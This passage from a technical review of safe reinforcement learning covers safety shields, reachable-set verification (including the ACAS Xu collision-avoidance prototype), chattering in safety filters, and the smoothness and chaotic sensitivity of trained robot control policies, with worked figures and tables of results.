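*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines a bound of this kind with the induction for recoverable states. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets a robot learn on the real system with a cautious prior policy as a backup. Safety means that the expected discounted cost of an episode stays within a budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

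The proof has the same structure as Bastani's. If the test passes, the robot can switch to the prior policy one step later and still keep the cost within its limit. If the test fails, the robot switches now, and the cost stays within the limit because the previous test passed. Wendl and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz, but they make no such assumption about the learning policy or the switching rule.

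The pessimistic estimate takes the expected cost under the learned model and adds a penalty at every step. The penalty is the model's uncertainty multiplied by

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ,

where C̄ reflects the largest cost per step, γ is the discount factor, n is the number of state variables, β scales the model's uncertainty to a confidence bound, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Apart from constants, this is a total-variation bound. A shift of d in the next state changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.4d/σ, and future discounted costs can be as large as C̄/(1 − γ), so the expected cost changes by at most a multiple of C̄d/(σ(1 − γ)). Wendl and colleagues take the precise inequality from earlier work by Sukhija and colleagues.

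As the noise tends to zero, λ grows without limit. This does not make the system unsafe, because a larger penalty only makes the prior policy take over sooner, but the learning policy then rarely acts unless the model is almost certain. The penalty can be prohibitive even with moderate noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.05, λ is about 12,000, so a model uncertainty of 0.001 adds about 12 to the cost of a step whose real cost is at most 1.

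The guarantee is also weaker than a shield's, because it limits the expected cost but does not rule out a collision in any particular run. Costs are discounted, so when γ is 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states as future work.

In their experiments, an ensemble of neural networks replaced the theoretical model, and disagreement between the networks served as the measure of uncertainty. They trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a prior policy designed in a simulator. Over five training runs, the car's average reward roughly doubled while its cost stayed within the budget.

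### Splitting reachable sets

A program can also verify a discontinuous policy directly. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states and calculates which states the system can reach after one decision, then after two, and so on. When a set crosses a switching surface, the program splits it along the surface and follows each piece under the action the policy takes on that side. If no piece ever touches the unsafe region, the system is safe from every permitted starting state.

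Suppose the shielded car is moving at 10 m/s, somewhere between 47.9 and 48.1 metres, and decides every 0.1 seconds. The cut is at 47.99 metres. If the car is behind the cut, it accelerates once more, then brakes and stops between 99.91 and 100 metres. If it is past the cut, it brakes at once and stops between 97.99 and 98.1 metres. Splitting the interval of positions into these two pieces is enough to prove that the car always stops in time.

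The program has to keep the pieces separate, though. If it enclosed both in one rectangle after the first step, the rectangle would include a state with the front-most position, 49.095 metres, and the highest speed, 10.1 m/s. No real car is in that state, but a car that was would stop 10 centimetres past the wall's surface, so the program would raise a false alarm.

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to decision trees, which choose an action by comparing one state variable at a time with a constant. Tools for neural network controllers rely on similar states receiving similar actions, so they do not suit decision trees. A small tree from Schilling and colleagues' presentation balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart one way if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most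 −0.201, and the other way otherwise.

Schilling and colleagues' program represents a set of states by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. At each decision, it encloses the set in a box and compares the box with the decision tree's first test. If the whole box lies on one side, the program follows that branch. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and follows both branches. Schilling and colleagues prove that the enclosures include every state the system can reach, though they may also include states it cannot. The enclosures also cover the time between decisions, when a quadrotor can leave a safe corridor and return before the next check. If a new set lies inside sets the program has already explored, the proof extends to unlimited time.

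The cart-pole tree has three leaves, so the number of pieces can triple with each decision and reach 59,049 after ten decisions, or a fifth of a second. Usually most sets lie on one side of a cut and so are not split. But Schilling and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-complete even for very simple dynamics over a limited time, so no efficient method is known for the worst case. Over unlimited time, no algorithm can decide every case.

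Two papers from 2026 build on the same idea. *VESPA* verifies trees in discrete time and represents sets as boxes. The tree's cuts are parallel to the axes, so every piece is again a box, and comparing a box with the unsafe region takes constant time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* takes a controller that is constant within each region, along with a finite list of alternative actions and a verification budget, and searches for a modified controller that such enclosures certify as safe.

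### The aircraft collision-avoidance prototype

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In an early prototype, 45 neural networks chose among five commands (a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn). Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the prototype's safety by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The command is then constant within each grid cell, so running the network once gives the command for the whole cell. The network's size and internal structure do not affect the method.

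Bak and Tran work backwards from the collision states, which they divide into small sets. For each set, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. If the networks give the required command in every grid cell that this earlier set touches, Bak and Tran keep the whole set. Otherwise, they cut it along the cell boundaries and keep only the parts where the command matches. If any set can be traced back to two aircraft that start out of range of each other, the system permits a collision. If none can, the rounded system is safe.

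The first attempt covered all operating speeds with about 1.27 million sets and usually found a collision in less than a minute. The aircraft still collided when Bak and Tran replayed these cases with the original networks, without rounding. The failures occurred under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π. The networks' input therefore jumped although the aircraft had barely moved, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

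A proof covering 3.7 million cases showed that the rounded system is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Another collision was found at 964 feet per second. Random simulation would have missed it. In 150 million simulated encounters of that type, in which the aircraft's altitudes converge, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

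An earlier method took 227 processor-hours to verify a simpler version of the system at two fixed speeds. Bak and Tran verified the larger networks at the same speeds in 60.6 seconds. Their server could have used at most about two processor-hours in that time, so their method reduced computation at least a hundredfold.

The proof applies only to the rounded system, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to fly with the rounding switched on. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods can extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

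### Computing the shield itself

Reachable sets can also produce a shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) divides the state space into cells and determines, for each cell and action, which cells the system can reach next. It marks a cell unsafe if every action there can lead to an unsafe cell, and repeats this test until no more cells become unsafe. The shield then permits an action only if all the cells it can lead to are among those that remain. The proof is the same induction as for recoverable states, applied to cells.

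The test case is a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion by deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a paper on a tool for synthesising compact shields, uses a version in which a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres above the ground. The paper compared two ways of finding the reachable cells. Computing guaranteed enclosures took 41 hours, while simulating a few sample points from each cell took 19 minutes and gave a largely similar shield.

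The faster method does not prove safety, because its samples can miss a dangerous transition. On a coarser grid, the sparsest sampling produced a shield that let the ball stop. With denser sampling, statistical tests put the chance of safety at 99.9999% or more. The guaranteed method found no shield on that grid, possibly because its enclosures were too large.

The fine grid has 520,000 cells for two variables, height and velocity. At the same resolution, a system with four variables would need about 270 billion. A better choice of variables can reduce the number of cells needed. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) replaces the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant between bounces if there is no air resistance. A much coarser grid is then enough, and the resulting shield has a similar shape.

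### Safety without progress

All these safety proofs can hold even if the shield never lets the nominal policy act. On the Hopper robot, which has eleven observed variables, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield intervened at every step because the region in which their linear backup controller could provably balance the robot was too small. The robot stayed upright and collected the full survival bonus of 1,000 points without any contribution from the learned policy. They also expect the Gaussian process to become computationally demanding beyond about 20 state variables.

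In Bastani's cart-pole experiment, the backup policy affected how far the cart could travel safely. The task was to go as far as possible without dropping the pole. With a shield that could only keep the system inside the invariant set, the cart was safe in every run but barely moved. Adding a recovery policy, which can bring the system back to that set from further away, let the cart travel further with the same safety record. Shielding was most useful when Bastani extended the task from the 200 steps used in training to 1,000. The unshielded policy was then almost never safe, while both shielded versions remained safe throughout.

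A learned model reduces performance further because the nominal policy can propose actions that the training data do not cover. The shield must allow for a large model error on those actions, so it usually rejects them. In a cart-pole task that rewarded a target speed, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield averaged 31 points. The best shield that used the exact dynamics averaged 65, although the results varied widely between runs. Two methods that only discourage violations averaged 152 and 171 but did not keep the system safe every time.

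A guarantee about the task needs a separate argument, which need not involve L_π either. Wendl and colleagues prove one for SOOPER by bounding the total shortfall in reward, summed over episodes, relative to the best policy within the budget. If the information needed to learn the dynamics grows slowly enough, this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall tends to zero. As the model improves, the prior policy has to take over less often. The proof again depends on random noise, and its bound becomes useless as the noise disappears.

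## Experiments in simulation and on robots

Reinforcement learning often produces policies that jump between extreme actions, and these policies can perform well. In 2021, Seyde and colleagues tested how well a policy could perform using only extreme actions. A standard policy network outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, but theirs output, for each actuator, the probability of choosing one extreme over the other.

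### Policies that use only the extremes

Seyde and colleagues made this change in four learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) and trained them on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has simulated machines including a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The two-action policies generally learned as well as the Gaussian ones and matched the best results of the time. The paper gives learning curves from four runs per setting but no table of scores, which is enough to call the two about equal but not to give a precise difference. Two-action policies did worse on a cart-pole task that penalises large actions, because they kept incurring the penalty while balancing the pole. They also did worse with SAC on the cart-pole tasks and with DreamerV2 on a task that involves spinning an object.

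The Gaussian policies were also close to bang-bang. They mostly chose extreme actions on the walker, quadruped and spinning tasks. On the cart-pole, they used extreme actions to swing the pole up and small ones to balance it. On every task except the humanoid, a two-action policy trained to copy a Gaussian policy did about as well as a Gaussian policy trained the same way.

After training, Seyde and colleagues delayed sensor readings by six steps, froze or zeroed some of them, added noise, and cut the decision rate to between a tenth and a quarter of normal. Policies restricted to extreme actions and unrestricted policies lost similar amounts of reward. This comes close to a transfer test, and the restriction did no visible harm. But the unrestricted policies also favoured extreme actions, and the researchers measured reward instead of the distance between trajectories.

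Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's inertia acts as a low-pass filter on abrupt changes in force. The size of the effect depends on how long each action lasts. For the car, the velocity difference of 0.2 m/s after one decision would shrink to 0.02 m/s at 100 decisions per second.

Penalties on large or changing actions reduced bang-bang behaviour, but the resulting gaits were only slightly more robust, and the quadruped earned less of its original reward. When rewards were rare, a penalty could also keep Gaussian policies from learning the task, because they avoided the penalty by barely acting. The two-action policy could not avoid the penalty, so it kept exploring and solved the task.

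*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) applied the two-action approach to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the best. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) started with two actions per actuator and increased the number to nine during training. With this method, action penalties made control noticeably smoother with little loss of the original reward. They also found that two-action control does not suit a task in which the policy sets a simulated robot arm's velocities instead of its accelerations. This fits the low-pass explanation, because a velocity command skips one stage of smoothing.

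In a newer comparison on eight tasks, *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) found that two-action MPO was still the best method for making the walker run, 3.4% ahead of SGQN. SGQN, which started with three actions per actuator and ended with an average of 7.5, scored highest on four tasks. Extreme actions are therefore still competitive on these benchmarks, but not always best.

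How often a trained policy takes actions near their limits depends on the learning method as well as the task, so an engineer has to measure whether a policy is nearly bang-bang. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in one maze task with a humanoid, 0.7% of action components were beyond 95% of their limit with one method and 92.3% with another.

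Real equipment tolerates such policies less well than simulators do. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a low-pass filter on the policy's output as critical for protecting a laboratory cart-pole from damage.

### Chattering near a constraint

A shield can add rapid changes even when the nominal policy is smooth. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) measured and reduced this effect in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. At every decision, their filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the system within its limits and ends in a safe set, despite any model error up to a known bound. The standard version picks the sequence whose first action is closest to the nominal policy's action.

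The standard filter chatters because it minimizes only the size of the present correction. The nominal policy drives the system towards a limit, and the filter does not intervene until a large correction is necessary. That correction can push the system back to where the nominal action is safe, and the policy then drives it towards the limit again. Chattering can occur even when the policy has no jumps. If the model is linear and the constraints have flat sides, the filter's action varies continuously with the state, but a steep response applied at intervals can still overshoot.

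Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the objective so that the filter minimises a weighted sum of its corrections over the next M steps. It predicts the future nominal actions by simulating the nominal policy on the model. A small correction now can prevent a large one later, so the filter intervenes earlier and more gently. The set of permitted sequences stays the same, so the safety proof still holds.

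They used four measures:

- the overall size of the corrections
- the largest single correction
- the number of steps with a correction of at least 10% of the applied action
- the overall rate of change of the applied action, which rises sharply with chattering

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues simulated a cart-pole that had to follow a moving target without tilting its pole more than 9.2 degrees. They tested one conventional and two learned controllers, each from ten starting states. Compared with the standard filter, the new filter reduced the rate of change by up to 73%, the largest correction by up to 52% and the overall size of the corrections by up to 25%. The standard filter chattered even though the model was very accurate (its largest one-step error was 0.0014). Looking ten steps ahead increased computing time by about 60%.

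They then flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. Its controller tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter had to keep the quadrotor within 0.75 metres of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. The table shows averages over five flights with each filter. The rate penalty is an older remedy that penalises any change in the action.

| Filter | Rate of change of the action | Largest correction (m) | Corrected steps, out of 497 |
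|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| One step | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step with rate penalty | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |
| 2 steps | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| 5 steps | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| 10 steps | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

Looking ten steps ahead reduced the peak-to-peak oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 cm, but the filter intervened at 39% of steps instead of 15%. The rate penalty led to even more interventions, and in simulation it distorted a fast movement that was already safe.

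The evidence for reduced chattering is good, because the effect is large and appears both in simulation and in flight. The study provides less evidence about safety. In the cart-pole test, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used only starting states from which the standard filter already succeeded. The quadrotor flew with a conventional controller and always started from the same place.

The study also shows how chattering could undermine a guarantee that does not depend on L_π. The proof needs a bound ε on the model error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured ε as 0.0449 for the quadrotor, using trajectories flown to identify the model, but they warn that such a bound may not hold for rapid changes in the action that those trajectories did not include. A chattering shield may therefore make the real ε larger than the measured one.

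### Barrier filters between samples

The usual proof for a barrier filter assumes that the filter updates the action continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals and holds it in between. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference can make the filter fail.

The failure occurs where ∇h·g is zero or nearly zero. As in the disc example, this happens when the object is at rest, and the filter then lets the nominal action through. In continuous time, the filter becomes active again as soon as the system starts to move, but in discrete time the nominal action continues unchecked until the next sample.

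At that sample the velocity is still small, and so is ∇h·g, so even a slight shortfall in the barrier condition can require a huge correction. In a simulation with a constant nominal action of −0.1, the filtered action swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set even though the filter made a decision every millisecond.

Brunke and colleagues repeated the test on a Crazyflie 2.1 that had to avoid hitting the floor. The nominal policy set the thrust 5% of the quadrotor's weight below what it needed to hover, and the filter updated every 0.167 seconds. Starting from rest, the quadrotor would fall about 7 mm and reach 8 cm/s in one unchecked interval. With the standard filter, the thrust varied rapidly between 14% of the weight below the hovering level and 37% above it, and the quadrotor left its safe set. The paper describes one flight for each of three remedies:

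| Remedy | Result in flight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Favour a backup policy where ∇h·g is small | Much less chattering, and the quadrotor stayed in the safe set | Needs a suitable backup policy |
| Rotate the safe set so that the filter is inactive only where the nominal policy is safe | No chattering or violations | Needs a new check that the rotated set works |
| Use a smaller safe set with flat sides, chosen so that ∇h·g is never zero | No chattering, with brief exits from the smaller set but not the original one | Gives up a large part of the safe set |

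The backup remedy adds a term to the filter's objective with weight r/‖∇h·g‖². With the flight settings, and before the barrier condition has any effect, the backup policy gets about 11% of the total weight at 10 cm/s, half at 3.6 cm/s and 93% at 1 cm/s, so the backup action fades in instead of switching on abruptly. But the weight depends on speed, not on distance to the floor, so a perfectly still quadrotor in the middle of the safe set would keep hovering even if the nominal policy commanded a descent. Brunke and colleagues warn that the system can get stuck on the backup policy in this way.

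Using a smaller safe set is the same idea as making the car stay at least v from the wall at low speed. A margin is still needed, because there were brief exits during the flight, which Brunke and colleagues attribute to model error or slow sampling.

### Switching and optimisation in spacecraft docking

Replacing the action does not always cause chattering either. Dunlap and colleagues simulated a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another from almost ten kilometres away, with a speed limit that fell as it got closer, to 0.2 m/s at docking. They compared four filters. Each either replaced or optimised the action, and used either an explicit formula for the safe set or a simulation of the backup policy. All four kept the spacecraft within its limits in the simulations shown.

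Chattering occurred only with the filter that replaced the action and simulated the backup policy. Its backup steered the spacecraft towards a parking orbit, so each override worked against the approach, which the nominal controller then resumed. The replacement filter with an explicit formula kept the spacecraft exactly at the speed limit, which left the nominal controller little to undo. This suggests that a designer can reduce chattering by choosing a backup that holds the system at the boundary instead of driving it away.

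Each decision lasted one second, and the thrusters could push with up to 1 newton in either direction. Reversing full thrust for one decision therefore changes the velocity by 0.17 m/s, which is nearly the docking speed limit.

Over 100 simulations, the optimising filter with an explicit formula took on average 3.25 times as long to compute as the simplest replacement filter. The two filters that simulated the backup took 11 and 13 times as long. Dunlap and colleagues showed which design chattered but did not measure how much.

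### Training for smoothness

Training can also make the nominal policy smoother. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) reason that states which can follow the same previous state are similar and should receive similar actions. Their method, ASAP, trains part of the policy network to predict the next action from the previous state, and penalises the difference between this prediction and the action the policy chooses. Another penalty discourages changes in the rate at which the action changes.

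The smoothness score weights each frequency in the action signal by its strength, and a lower score means smoother actions. The score fell by an average of 43% with PPO over six simulated tasks, and by 28% with SAC. The table shows two legged locomotion tasks.

| Algorithm and task | Return without ASAP | Return with ASAP | Smoothness score without | Smoothness score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2,902 | 2,691 | 1.709 | 0.179 |
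| PPO, Walker | 2,654 | 3,128 | 1.764 | 0.345 |
| SAC, Hopper | 3,349 | 3,448 | 0.856 | 0.498 |
| SAC, Walker | 4,476 | 4,665 | 0.823 | 0.578 |

The changes in return are small compared with the variation in results. With PPO on Hopper, for example, the standard deviation was about 1,000. The improvement in smoothness is much clearer. In a more realistic simulator, a robot arm's average distance from its target also fell, from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. On a cube-lifting task, the average return hardly changed but its standard deviation doubled, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to poorer exploration in some training runs. They did not test the method on a real robot.

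The smoothness score measures how the action changes over time on the trajectories the system followed, not L_π, although the method is based on Lipschitz continuity. A policy that jumps at a surface the system rarely crosses can therefore have an excellent score. The penalties also reduce typical differences between actions without limiting the largest one. If an engineer then adds a switching shield, the smoother policy reduces the jump only if its action at the switching surface is closer to the backup action.

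### How fast trained policies separate trajectories

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, which is closer to the closed-loop constant. It is the average exponential rate at which a tiny gap between two trajectories grows. When λ is positive, the gap grows by a factor of about e^λ per step, and when it is negative, the trajectories converge. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ as the time beyond which predicting the state becomes effectively meaningless.

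Young and Pugeault trained SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3 three times on each of seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks. They shifted each of 20 starting states by 0.0001 and tracked the gap between the original and shifted trajectories for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small. With SAC and TD3, the Lyapunov exponent was negative on the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole. On the walker and cheetah tasks, it was positive for every algorithm but zero for a controller that did nothing, so the sensitivity came from the trained policies. In one example, tilting a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different trajectory after about 50 steps.

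For DreamerV3 on the walking task, λ was 0.161. A gap between two trajectories then grows by a factor of 1.175 per step, doubling about every four steps, and a gap of 0.0001 would reach 1 after 57 steps. No fixed norm can make the closed-loop constant L_cl smaller than e^λ, which is 1.175 here. A transfer bound with this value multiplies the model error by nearly 60 million over 100 steps. Small gaps really do grow at this rate until the walker's limited range of movement stops them, so the large number does not come from a careless calculation. The policy still scored about 949 out of a possible 1,000, so two trajectories can be very different and both be good.

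Young and Pugeault then added a training penalty on the spread of DreamerV3's predicted futures. The exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 on the standing task but only to 0.141 on the walking task, and it rose on one cart-pole task.

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) obtained larger reductions. They ran a trained policy from 128 starting states, kept the trajectory with the highest reward, and trained the policy further to follow it. This method resembles the earlier designs in which a second controller steers the machine along a planned path. The table gives the exponents and returns before and after this extra training.

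| Algorithm and task | λ before | λ after | Steps for a gap to double, before | Steps, after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Walker Walk | 0.066 | 0.005 | 10 | 147 | 976 | 974 |
| SAC, Walker Run | 0.084 | 0.011 | 8 | 65 | 759 | 735 |
| SAC, Humanoid Walk | 0.192 | 0.003 | 4 | 204 | 920 | 940 |
| PPO, Walker Walk | 0.046 | 0.053 | 15 | 13 | 961 | 904 |
| PPO, Walker Run | 0.107 | 0.064 | 6 | 11 | 656 | 635 |

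The paper describes the improvement as roughly tenfold for both algorithms, but its figures support this only for SAC. With PPO, the exponent fell by at most a factor of about three, and on Walker Walk it rose slightly, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. PPO also barely learned the humanoid tasks, so its low exponents there are weak evidence about useful policies. All the average exponents remained positive, so small gaps still grew, but much more slowly with SAC.

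These policies had no shield, and a Lyapunov exponent would be a poor way to detect a shield's jump. *GIFT* calculates the exponent from derivatives. A bang-bang policy's derivative is zero everywhere except on its switching surface, so this method would treat the action as constant. Tracking a small but finite gap between two trajectories helps only a little. Suppose the gap is 0.0001 metres and the switching surface falls inside it about once in 10,000 steps. A switch that widens the gap to 0.2 metres raises its logarithm by 7.6, which adds less than 0.001 per step to the average exponent.

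### Testing a transfer bound directly

None of these experiments measures L_cl for a shielded policy or compares a transfer bound with the gap between a model and a machine. Zou and colleagues recorded collisions in their robot test, but not that gap. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the model error, and Young and Pugeault measured how fast small gaps grow, but the two groups used different systems.

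The published quadrotor model has an L_x of 1.067 in the Euclidean norm, with position in metres and velocity in metres per second. For a fixed plan of ten steps, or 0.4 seconds, the measured model error of 0.0449 gives a bound of about 0.61 on the gap. That is larger than the quadrotor's speed limit of 0.5 m/s. The commanded position must stay within 0.25 metres of the current one, so two commands at the same state can differ by at most 0.5 metres. A difference of that size would add about 0.14 to the gap in one step, roughly three times the model error. The study does not report how far the quadrotor departed from the model over ten steps, a comparison that would show whether 0.61 is realistic or far too large.

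A suitable experiment would have four parts:

1. Measure the model error using the commands the shield actually issues, including rapid switches.
2. Find the switching surface in a simulator by repeatedly halving the distance between a state where the shield overrides and one where it does not. Then start pairs of trajectories on opposite sides of it, 1 cm, 1 mm and 0.1 mm apart. If the ratio of the gap after one step to the starting gap levels off, its largest value is a lower estimate of L_cl. If the ratio grows about tenfold each time the starting gap shrinks tenfold, the closed loop has a jump.
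3. Run the model and the machine from the same starting state with the same shield. Record the gap at every step and whether the override is active in each system.
4. Repeat the runs with a continuous filter for the same nominal policy and safe set, and compare the gaps with the product bound, the error-tube bound and the bound on the chance of disagreement.

With random starting states, it would take many runs to find a case where the shield overrides the policy in the model but not on the machine, or the reverse. If such a mismatch occurs once in a thousand runs, an experimenter needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The experimenter could see the effect of a mismatch much sooner by starting some runs close to the switching surface, and could use runs from ordinary starting states to estimate how often mismatches occur.
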